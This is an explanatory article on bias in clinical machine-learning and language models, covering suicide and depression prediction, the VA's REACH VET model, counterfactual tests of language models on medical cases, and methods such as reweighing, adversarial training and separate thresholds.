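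The table compares the results of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for Black and White mothers. Some of the figures for service use come from the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. The ratio is the rate at which the model flagged Black mothers divided by the rate for White mothers. The gap is the percentage of labelled cases among Black mothers that the model found minus the same percentage for White mothers, in percentage points.

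| | Diagnosis: ratio | Diagnosis: gap | Service use: ratio | Service use: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.31 | −19 | 0.45 | −11 |
| Race removed | 0.61 | −5 | 0.63 | −4 |
| Reweighing | 0.79 | +2 | 0.85 | −2 |

The original model appears to have amplified the racial difference in the labels. White mothers had 2.06 times the odds of a diagnosis that Black mothers had, which means Black mothers were diagnosed at least 49% as often, but the model flagged them only 31% as often. For service use, the corresponding figures were at least 73% in the labels and 45% in the predictions. These comparisons are approximate because the odds are adjusted for other risk factors and the flag rates are not.

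If a clinic had offered scarce appointments to the women the model flagged, Black mothers would have received few of them. With the study's mix of Black and White mothers, about 1,770 of every 10,000 flagged women would have been Black. Removing race would have raised the number to about 2,970, and reweighing would have raised it to about 3,530. Black mothers made up 41% of the two groups, so flagging both groups at the same rate would have made the number 4,090.

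Removing race reduced bias less than reweighing did because other information in the claims can still reveal race. Prejudice Remover, which penalizes the model during training when its predictions depend on race, also reduced bias more than removing race did. But the researchers measured all these improvements against recorded diagnoses and service use. A gap near zero means that the model found similar shares of the diagnosed women in each racial group. It does not show how well the model works for women whom doctors had not diagnosed.

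### Suicide after a mental health visit

Death by suicide is a more definite outcome than a diagnosis, but it is extremely rare. Yates Coley and colleagues tested whether models could predict suicide equally well across racial groups (Kaiser Permanente, *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models*, 2021). They used data from 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 patients of seven US health systems. The models used diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier care, demographic details and answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire to estimate the chance of suicide within 90 days of a visit.

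Only 768 patients died by suicide within 90 days of a visit. Many had made several visits in that period, so the data include 3,143 visits followed by a suicide, about four per person. The last column of the table uses that average to estimate how many people each group's visits represent.

| Group | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
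| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 520 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 96 |
| No race recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 76 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 46 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 16 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 5 |

Coley and colleagues trained the models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. When the logistic regression flagged the 10% of visits it rated riskiest, it caught 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, 28% among patients with no recorded race, and 10% among Black patients. Picking 10% of all visits at random would have done as well for Black patients. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 53%, 29% and 7%, respectively.

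A shared threshold could explain part of this, since a group with a low recorded rate tends to get low scores. But it cannot explain the low AUCs for some groups, because each AUC measures how well a model ranks patients within a single group. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.83 for White patients, 0.64 for those with no recorded race and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Both models also had poor AUCs for Black patients but good ones for Hispanic and Asian patients.

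### Rare outcomes in small groups

The number of cases a model can learn from in each group is the group's number of visits multiplied by its outcome rate, so a small group with a low rate provides very few. Black patients made about 8% of the visits but only 2% of the visits that preceded a suicide. Predicting that 2% correctly barely lowers the average error that a model is typically trained to minimise.

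Testing is difficult for the same reason. The published sensitivities for Black patients, 10.0% and 6.7%, fit a test set with 30 relevant visits, of which the models caught three and two. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0% to 23%. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin m, researchers need about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,s(1-s)}{m^2}$$

cases. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of five points, that is 369. At the recorded rate for Black patients, it would take 6.6 million visits to collect that many, even if each came from a different person.

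Collecting data from the group itself helps, but the number of deaths can still be small. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* used records of 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian. No American Indian patients were reported in the validation sample of one earlier model. The newer study's records included 324 patients who had attempted suicide, but only 37 deaths.

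A model that predicts suicide attempts instead of deaths has many more cases to learn from. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a suicide attempt followed 0.65% of mental health visits within 90 days, while a suicide death followed 0.023%. Kaiser Permanente audited the suicide-attempt model it uses in Washington and found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance, though the larger number of cases may not be the only reason.

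A smaller dataset can still contain too few suicide attempts to measure a model's sensitivity reliably for each racial group. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports sensitivities of zero for Black patients in some tests, but its test data included only twelve Black patients with an attempt in mental health care and one in primary care, where sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%.

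Scarce data doesn't explain all of Coley and colleagues' results. The models did well for Asian patients, who had 187 relevant visits, but badly for patients with no recorded race, who had 313. Perhaps some patients with no recorded race had thin records because they had little contact with the health system. Coley and colleagues suggest something similar for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who face barriers to mental health care and are less likely to get a diagnosis when they do get care. Their records would then contain fewer of the warning signs the models use.

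### Deaths not recorded as suicide

The label may also be wrong, because officials must decide whether someone who died of an overdose, for example, intended to die. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded as either suicide or injury of undetermined intent. The odds of an undetermined verdict were 2.38 times as high for Black people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people, as for White people. Some undetermined deaths were not suicides, so these figures measure only the potential for error.

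When a suicide is not recognised as one, the model learns to treat the person's warning signs as harmless. The error also distorts testing, as overlooked disease does in chest X-ray datasets. If unrecognised suicides are more common in one group, the data understate both that group's risk and the number of its suicides that the model failed to predict.

Undetermined verdicts probably explain only a small part of the difference in recorded rates. In Coley and colleagues' data, the share of visits followed by suicide was 4.7 times as high among White patients as among Black patients. If 10 suicides were ruled undetermined for every 100 recorded among White patients, and 24 for every 100 among Black patients, correcting the labels would reduce the ratio only to 4.2. Correcting suicides recorded as accidents could reduce it further.

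### The Veterans Affairs model

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide model called REACH VET nationally since 2017. The model scores patients every month from their medical records, and VA staff contact those in the top 0.1% at each facility and review their care. The original version used 61 variables, which the VA selected with penalised regression, a method that drops variables adding little to overall accuracy.

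*V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), a Fuller Project investigation published in The Markup, found that this version raised the scores of White men and of divorced or widowed men but gave no group of women a similar increase. The algorithm also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma to the VA.

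Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, replied that the agency had considered sexual trauma but that other variables predicted suicide better. That may be true on average but still be a poor reason to leave sexual trauma out. Women are about 9% of VA patients, and male veterans have a higher suicide rate, so men account for most of the deaths. A variable that matters mainly for women can therefore improve predictions for women considerably while barely improving them overall.

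The original model may also have been out of date. Its developers first worked with data from 2009 to 2011, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by the VA's John McCarthy. The suicide rate among female veterans rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, four times the increase among men.

None of this shows that the model amplified the difference between men and women. Showing that would require knowing how many of each sex it flagged, and the VA declined to provide data on flagged veterans. But with a cut-off as extreme as 0.1%, the model is likely to flag men at a much higher rate than women. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and men's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than women's. A threshold that flags 10% of men then flags 5.7% of women, a ratio of 1.8, while one that flags 0.1% of men flags 0.035% of women, a ratio of 2.9.

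The cut-off also makes the model miss nearly all suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found a false-negative rate for suicide of 98.1% overall and 82.4% for veterans involved with the criminal justice system. Ronald Kessler, who helped to build the model, told Government Executive (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that the top 0.1% account for 2% to 3% of VA suicides. Treating women equally within so small a group would therefore reach few of the women at risk. McCarthy reports that the programme is associated with fewer recorded suicide attempts but not with fewer deaths.

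The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity. Adding trauma and violence gives the model information it lacked about women. Removing race and ethnicity may have less effect than it seems to, because some of the model's predictors, which now number 650, describe the area where a veteran lives and could partly reveal race. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a short summary of the new model, describes its performance as equitable across demographic groups but gives no figures for them.

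### Depression in four study populations

Surveys avoid some of the problems of medical records because researchers can ask everyone the same questions. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, compared four datasets whose depression labels came at least partly from questionnaires or self-report:

| Dataset | People | Share labelled depressed | Source of the label |
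|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN, US children at risk of maltreatment | 911 | 40% | Self-report at age 18 |
| FUUS, students in Nice | 4,184 | 13% | Short screen, then a clinical assessment |
| NHANES, US population sample | 36,259 | 9% | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 4% | Later hospital diagnosis or self-report |

The researchers examined sex, ethnicity, nationality, age, income, education, heart disease and diabetes, though not every dataset recorded all of these. They trained a logistic regression and a model built from decision trees, and the two gave similar results.

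Sensitivity was usually higher in groups with more depression labels. It was higher for women than for men by 41 percentage points in LONGSCAN, 17 points in NHANES and 11 points in UK Biobank. Among the French students, whose depression rates did not differ by sex, the difference in sensitivity was not significant. Sensitivity was also higher for people with low incomes, heart disease or diabetes, and for foreign students in Nice. Most differences between ethnic groups were not significant, but the LONGSCAN model's sensitivity was significantly lower for Black people than for white people.

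Dang and colleagues attribute the smaller sex gaps in NHANES and UK Biobank to their larger samples and greater number of features. The datasets also differ in age, label and depression rate, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the smaller gaps. Still, the pattern is consistent with Leino and colleagues' calculation for weak features. The LONGSCAN model had a balanced accuracy of 62%, only slightly better than chance, and sex was its most important feature. The student model was equally weak, but there was no sex difference in its labels for it to exaggerate.

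They then tried five remedies:

- **Suppression** removes the sensitive attribute and retrains the model.
- **Reweighing** changes how much each training example counts, as in the anorexia study.
- **The disparate impact remover** adjusts the other features within each group, as in the phone study.
- **Calibrated equalised odds** alters the model's predicted risks to bring the groups' false-negative rates closer together.
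- **Population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment (PSTA)**, the researchers' own method, lowers the decision threshold for groups whose cases the model misses most often.

PSTA sets each disadvantaged group's threshold so that the model's sensitivity for that group matches its sensitivity for the whole population in the training data. The other groups keep the standard threshold of 50%. In the clinic described at the start, the model found 80% of the women with a depression label and 45% of the men with one, or 68% overall. PSTA would lower the men's threshold until the model found about 137 of the 200 men with the label instead of 90. The men's rate would still be 12 points below the women's, because PSTA matches it to the overall rate and not to the women's rate.

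The method addresses a disparity in UK Biobank, where men received lower risk scores than women whether or not they later became depressed. A shared threshold therefore missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. Dang and colleagues write that the shared threshold also caused more false alarms among men, but lower scores should cause fewer. Lowering the threshold for men would add false alarms.

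The score used to compare the remedies combined balanced accuracy with the largest difference in sensitivity between any two groups, giving accuracy more weight. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, PSTA scored best in 18, reweighing in 12, the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalised odds in one each, and suppression in none. The score favours PSTA somewhat because its fairness component measures exactly what PSTA adjusts.

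The best method depended on the data and on how a clinic would respond to a flagged patient. PSTA finds more cases but also raises more false alarms, which Dang and colleagues think suits primary care, where a doctor can follow up cheaply. They prefer reweighing or the disparate impact remover in specialist care, because these also reduce false alarms in the advantaged group. No method worked well for sex in LONGSCAN, where all five substantially reduced accuracy. Correcting for one attribute often worsened fairness for another, particularly with suppression.

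### Changing the label, the data or the output

Suppose a training dataset covers 1,000 Black mothers and 1,000 White mothers, and 200 in each group have postpartum depression. If doctors diagnose all 200 depressed White mothers but only 100 of the depressed Black mothers, the other 100 depressed Black mothers will have the label "healthy" in the data.

Changing the label is meant to recover those 100 women. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) used high scores on screening questionnaires, instead of diagnoses, as the labels for 19,430 patients. Both the gap in labels and the direction of the bias then reversed. Racial and ethnic minority patients had more positive labels than White patients, and the models missed a smaller share of their cases.

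With the new label, AUCs were between 0.60 and 0.64, which Wong and colleagues call modest, although Contemporary OB/GYN's *EHR-based models show promise in predicting postpartum depression* (2024) calls the performance strong. Only patients who were screened have a screening score, so unequal screening can still distort the data. For suicide, questionnaires are a poor substitute for better death records. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides among VA patients occurred in people who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts. One alternative is to re-examine the deaths. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study in which software trained on written accounts of Black people's deaths was better at identifying suicides among Black people.

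Reweighing would leave the 100 undiagnosed mothers labelled healthy. It would count each diagnosed Black mother as 1.5 people and each diagnosed White mother as 0.75, so that both groups appeared to have a depression rate of 15%. The model would no longer learn that Black mothers are at lower risk, but it would learn the signs of depression from the Black mothers whom doctors had diagnosed. It could still miss the undiagnosed mothers if their symptoms were different. *Preparing for the bedside*, which compares versions of reweighing for use in a hospital, acknowledges that its recorded rates probably reflect treatment rather than true illness.

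Adjusting the output doesn't change the labels or the model's ranking of patients. A lower threshold for Black mothers would flag more of them, including some of the undiagnosed if the model scored those women above healthy ones. Where the ranking is poor, most of the extra flags are false alarms. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, summarising Coley and colleagues' study, warns that separate thresholds could expose low-risk people to unnecessary and intrusive interventions. The AUC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 0.60. If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold low enough to catch 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide in this group would flag nearly half of all the group's visits.

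## Language models that read clinical notes

Diagnosis codes leave out much of what doctors and nurses write about their patients. Language models can use this free text, and some health and care services already rely on them to summarise it. A model trained on clinical notes might learn, for instance, that staff describe one group as refusing treatment more often than another. Its output could repeat, strengthen or reverse that association. For most language models, researchers can't tell which has happened because they don't know how strong the association was in the training text.

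### Predicting a missing word

ClinicalBERT is a partial exception, because researchers can access the clinical notes it learned from. The notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The model learned by predicting hidden words. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether the model's predictions depend on a patient's race and sex.

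Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, described the patient in each as a "black female", a "white male" and so on, and hid one word. The audit then measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested" for each group, compared with white men.

Soetan also counted how often each word appeared in notes about patients of each race. A result was a "contradiction" if the model's probabilities and the word counts differed between groups in opposite directions, and a "reflection" if they differed in the same direction. "Refused" was a contradiction, since it appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

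Of 32 results, 21 (65.6%) were contradictions. For Black patients, 12 of 15 (80%) were. Soetan concludes that most of the bias came from the model rather than the notes, and calls this amplification.

The contradiction rate doesn't measure amplification as defined here, because a contradiction reverses a difference rather than exaggerating it. If the model had doubled the difference for "refused", Soetan's method would have counted that as a reflection.

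If the model's predictions were unrelated to the notes, about half of the results would be contradictions. A rate of 21 in 32 could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). The rate for Black patients is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), but that calculation treats the results as independent, even though six of the 12 contradictions come from three words, each counted once for men and once for women.

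The audit describes all 32 results as statistically significant but lists only 17 significant results. Of the 16 listed results that have word rates by race, 13 are contradictions, so the high contradiction rate does not depend on the other results.

The word rates are a more serious problem because they are consistent with samples of only about 13,000 words of notes about Black patients and 2,100 about Asian patients. "Agitated" would have appeared six times in the sample about Black patients. If it had appeared five times, the result for that word would have changed from a contradiction to a reflection.

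ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on books, Wikipedia and biomedical papers. The associations could have come from those texts, so even reliable contradictions would not show that ClinicalBERT introduced them. Running the same test on the earlier model would help settle the question, but Soetan does not report doing so.

The model may also have learned little about race from the notes. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's database, whereas the model learned only from text. If a note didn't mention or hint at the patient's race, the model could not have linked that note's wording to race. Soetan acknowledges that descriptions like the ones in the test may be rare in the notes, which makes the earlier training a more likely source.

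The audit is reasonable evidence that ClinicalBERT's predictions change with the patient's stated race and sex, but weak evidence about why. It doesn't support Soetan's claim that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

### Changing only the patient's sex or race

Most studies of newer language models use a counterfactual test. Researchers write two versions of the same record that differ only in the patient's described sex, race or other attribute, and compare the model's outputs. If A is the attribute, X is the rest of the record and Ŷ is the output, a model passes when

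$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid A=a,X=x)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid A=a,X=x)$$

This means that the probability of each output y stays the same when the researchers change the attribute from its real value, a, to a′.

The test can show that a demographic label affects the output, but it doesn't measure amplification. A model would fail the test if it used sex only to reproduce the difference in its training labels, and would pass if it never received the patient's sex, even if it amplified that difference through related features.

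Measuring amplification would also require the training data, which the developers of most large language models have not released. If a model recommends a treatment 10% more often for one group, the difference in its training text could have been 5% or 20%.

Real disease rates can serve as a rough substitute for the rates in a model's training text. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven models generated artificial patient records for 20 diseases. For five of the models, the ratio of men to women differed significantly from the real ratio in 17 or 18 diseases. These models could have either exaggerated or understated the real imbalance, and the training text may not have matched the real ratio either.

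### Summaries of older people's care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied the counterfactual test to the records of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrote each record with the person's sex changed. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in length, not counting gendered words. Four models then summarised both versions under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

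Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. It used words about physical health 5% more often for men than for women, and words about mental health 8% more often. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. One summary for a man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the version for a woman mentioned only "health complications".

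Gemma's summaries for men and women differed mostly because the women's left information out, rather than because the men's added it. Rickman searched for diagnoses that were not in the original records and found only 18 across all four models.

Part of the difference may come from how the summaries began. Gemma used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often opened a woman's summary by saying what the text described. Such openings leave less room for details about the person, which might also explain why both "able" and "unable" were more common for men.

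The omissions could still matter, because social workers use such records to decide who needs care and how quickly. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decisions.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. For example, it used 13,696 words about physical health for women and 13,618 for men. Llama 3 had prepared the records itself, which might have made them easier for it to summarise consistently, but this preparation changed little except spelling, punctuation and sex. Rickman also cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when summarising Wikipedia material, so this result may not apply to other tasks.

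### Emergency cases with different labels

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues used the same approach to test treatment decisions. They wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of a language model. Each case had one version without social details and 23 others with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine models decided how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

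The final paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

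The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. In the 2024 version, labels significantly changed the urgency rating in only two of the nine models. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two, rated urgency 2.7% higher when patients were labeled Black than when the same patients had no label. Labels changed all nine models' recommendations for mental health assessments, and the largest reported increase was 73.3%, in GPT-4o's recommendations for patients labeled unhoused.

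Some of these differences may not be mistakes. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient whom they would send home to rest if the patient had housing. Some groups have higher rates of mental illness, which could justify assessing them somewhat more often. It is harder to think of a medical reason to order more scans for high-income patients with the same symptoms.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-5 and found that it recommended mental health assessments in 100% of cases with certain LGBTQIA+ labels. This is difficult to defend because the cases were ordinary emergencies. The paper reports that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, whose comparable figures it gives as 41% to 73%. But those match two figures that the 2024 paper reported as increases over the unlabelled version, not as rates, so the comparison may be invalid.

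*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the test to OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature. The system's decisions about urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across labels, but its recommendations for mental health screening differed sharply, possibly because clinical guidelines are more specific about how to treat chest pain than about which emergency patients need a mental health assessment.

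### Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), by Bouguettaya and colleagues, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a smaller medical model based on Llama 3. The researchers gave each model ten psychiatric cases in three versions: one that did not indicate the patient's race, one that implied the patient was African American, and one that stated it. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist then rated the 120 answers for bias.

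The models showed little bias in their diagnoses but often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. An audit that checked only diagnoses would have missed most of the bias. NewMes-15 was the most biased and Gemini the least.

This study provides weaker evidence than the larger ones. It collected 120 answers from four models on three versions of ten cases, so each model answered each version of a case only once. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and some of the apparent effect of race could be random variation. The study also had no version with a white patient, so it cannot show whether stating any race would have changed the treatment.

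### Teams of models in emergency triage

Some developers now have several copies of a language model discuss a case, hoping that the copies will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They added "Black" or "White" to the description of each patient in 120 real emergency cases and changed no other words.

Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first rated the case separately, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They revised their ratings twice after seeing some or all of the others' answers, and the model then combined the five ratings into a final decision. The researchers tested five models with four communication patterns and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

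The version naming a Black patient received a more urgent average rating in 57 of the 60 runs, and the averages were equal in the other three. In US emergency departments, by contrast, Black patients tend to receive less urgent ratings than white patients. The models were therefore not simply copying that disparity, although they may have learned the opposite association from other text.

The effect was consistent but small. The published counts add up to about 7,200 pairs, and the two versions received the same final rating in about 92% of them. In the 559 pairs that differed, the Black patient's rating was more urgent in 438 and the white patient's in 121. The average gap was at most 0.07 of a level in every combination, whereas the models' ratings were typically wrong by 0.7 to 1 level.

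One case shows how a team of model copies can come to agree on a rating that differs by the patient's race. A 47-year-old man had a fever after a medical procedure. When the description called him white, all five copies rated him 3. When it called him Black, three copies rated him 2 and two rated him 3, but those two switched to 2 after seeing the others' ratings.

Wang and colleagues report that every model had at least one communication pattern that left its racial gap unchanged or widened it, but that the pattern differed between models. Random variation may explain much of this. The copies give their first ratings before any communication, so the pattern cannot affect them, yet Mistral's initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four patterns. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion, so the teams preserved the bias but did not generally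 amplify it.

The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers asked two of the models to explain their ratings. The final ratings for the Black and white versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race.

### Prompts, choice of model and removing the label

Telling a model not to discriminate is the simplest remedy, but its effects vary widely. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the *Nature Medicine* study. A similar instruction had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's assessments of depression from interview transcripts.

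In the triage teams, warning every copy about racial stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and raised the average gap from 0.044 to 0.071. Neither giving a fairness instruction only at the final step nor removing race from the text at that step changed the gap much, because the five ratings already contained the difference.

Choosing a different model can help more. Llama 3 did not produce the differences that Gemma did from the same care records. But a developer would have to test each model on the task it will perform. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese language models and found that the type and extent of bias depended on the task as well as the model.

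Removing race from the record for every copy in the team necessarily eliminated the gap, because it made the Black and white versions identical. Removing race barely changed the accuracy of the ratings in the 60 cases with a known triage level. The researchers also gave the five copies different versions of the patient, including one with no stated race. When all the copies could see one another's ratings, the gap between those given the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. The final step used the text without race, so this method also produced a single decision for all versions.

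Neither result shows that real Black and white patients would receive equal treatment, because their records may differ in other ways that reveal race or reflect unequal care. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) studies these indirect cues in patients' descriptions.

Removing a patient's sex could also remove information that a doctor needs, for example when abdominal pain might be a sign of pregnancy complications. Counterfactual tests are poorly suited to such cases. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy because changing the person's sex would have changed what the record meant, so the study does not measure how well the models summarise records in which sex matters most.

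## Mitigation methods compared on the same tasks

Methods for reducing bias include removing race from patient records and changing the training data, the way a model learns, or the threshold at which a clinic acts. Papers that introduce a method usually report success, but studies that tried many methods on the same patients rarely found one that consistently beat ordinary training. Most of these studies measured gaps in accuracy or missed cases rather than amplification, so they don't show whether a method brought the gap between groups in how often patients are flagged closer to the gap in their labels.

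### Reweighing and its effect on risk

Resampling changes how often a model sees each kind of patient. Developers discard examples from common groups or repeat examples from scarce ones. Reweighing keeps every patient, and one from group a with label y gets the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of patients who would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share who actually have it. In the clinic with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, where 40% of the women and 20% of the men have a depression label, the weights are:

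| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the label | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Women without it | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
| Men with the label | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Men without it | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |

In the weighted data, 30% of each sex is depressed, so sex alone no longer predicts the label. This helps if the original difference came from how the clinic recruited patients. But if women really are twice as likely as men to be depressed, the weighting removes a true difference in risk.

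If the model can recognise a patient's sex and learns the weighted data well, it multiplies every woman's odds of depression by 0.75/1.17, or 0.64, and every man's by 1.5/0.875, or 1.71. A woman and a man who each have a true risk of 50% then get scores of 39% and 63%, so the scores are no longer calibrated for either sex. At a threshold of 50%, the clinic would flag men whose true risk is above 37%, but women only if theirs is above 61%.

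Reweighing therefore removes amplification and also pushes the two sexes' flag rates toward equality, most strongly when the other features are weak predictors. For postpartum depression, it likewise brought Black and White mothers' flag rates closer together than their recorded diagnosis rates.

### Balancing the labels inflates the risks

Developers also resample to correct class imbalance, usually until half of the patients in the training data are sick. If p is the true prevalence, this multiplies every patient's predicted odds by (1 − p)/p. With a prevalence of 10%, the odds rise ninefold, so a patient with a 2% risk gets a score of about 16%, and one with a 10% risk gets 50%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUC does too.

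*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compares three corrections for class imbalance, using simulations and data on ovarian tumours. The corrections discard healthy patients, repeat sick ones or create artificial sick ones. All three made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of disease, and none improved the AUC. The corrected models found more of the sick patients, but moving the threshold of an uncorrected model had a similar effect.

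The inflation matters most when a clinic chooses its threshold on medical grounds. With the ninefold inflation, surgeons who operate at a predicted cancer risk of 10% would operate on patients whose true risk was only 1.2%.

Balancing the labels can also cause amplification. The earlier model, which gives every woman a risk of 40% and every man 20%, flags no one at a threshold of 50%. Balancing the labels raises these scores to 61% and 37%, so the model flags every woman and no man. Dividing the odds after training by the factor by which balancing raised them restores the original risks.

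### Changing the training objective or the decision

Worst-group training, known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group has the highest, instead of the average error. If L_g is the average error in group g and θ stands for the model's weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Training keeps raising the weight on the groups with the largest errors. This works well for a group that has few examples but clear signs of illness. If the group's errors come from faulty labels or from a disease that is harder to detect, they stay high however much weight the group gets, and other groups may lose accuracy with no benefit in return.

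Adversarial training, which researchers also tried on the recorded interviews, penalises the model when a second network can predict the group from its features:

$$\min_{\text{features}}\;L_{\text{disease}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{group}}$$

The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. One version removes all traces of the group, which pushes flag rates toward equality. A conditional version removes them separately among sick and healthy patients, so flag rates can still differ if the disease is more common in one group. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (2018), a Stanford study, was an early medical use of adversarial learning, applied to health records to make a heart-risk model's error rates vary less by race and sex.

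Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation. Developers keep the features the network has already learned and fit a new decision rule to them, often on more balanced data. The new rule can ignore a shortcut, but it cannot use a sign of disease that the earlier layers failed to extract. Alloula and colleagues' calculation implies that the new rule also cannot do much to narrow a gap in missed cases between two groups if the features of sick patients look nearly the same in both.

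Using separate thresholds for women and men doesn't change the model. It is the most direct way to remove amplification, because the clinic can choose thresholds that flag 40% of women and 20% of men. Separate thresholds can also equalise missed cases, but usually not while removing amplification. The clinic must know each patient's group, and if the scores were calibrated, it would treat some women and men with the same risk differently.

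Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, studied models that estimate cardiovascular risk to guide statin use. Adding fairness penalties during training generally gave no group more benefit than training the model normally and then choosing a treatment threshold based on the benefits and harms of statins. This conclusion assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group.

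Training a separate model for each group lets the same sign mean different things in different groups, but it did not help in the Facebook and anorexia studies.

### Benchmarks that favoured ordinary training

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested fairness penalties on health records from three large datasets. They trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital and a prolonged stay, and compared results by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. The penalties discouraged the models from giving different predictions to different groups. Some versions did this only among patients with the same outcome.

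The researchers then measured the model's performance within each group, its calibration, and how often it scored a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from another. Stronger penalties almost always worsened performance within groups, but their effects on calibration and on ranking across groups varied between datasets and outcomes.

Pfohl and colleagues add in a poster that such penalties cannot correct a mismeasured outcome or a badly chosen prediction target, such as cost in the care-management software. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, Pfohl recommends that developers first define the problem with clinicians and patients.

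Chest X-ray models gave similar results. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared nine methods and found that those designed to help the worst-served group did no better than balancing the data. Methods designed to equalise performance across groups did so by making it worse for every group.

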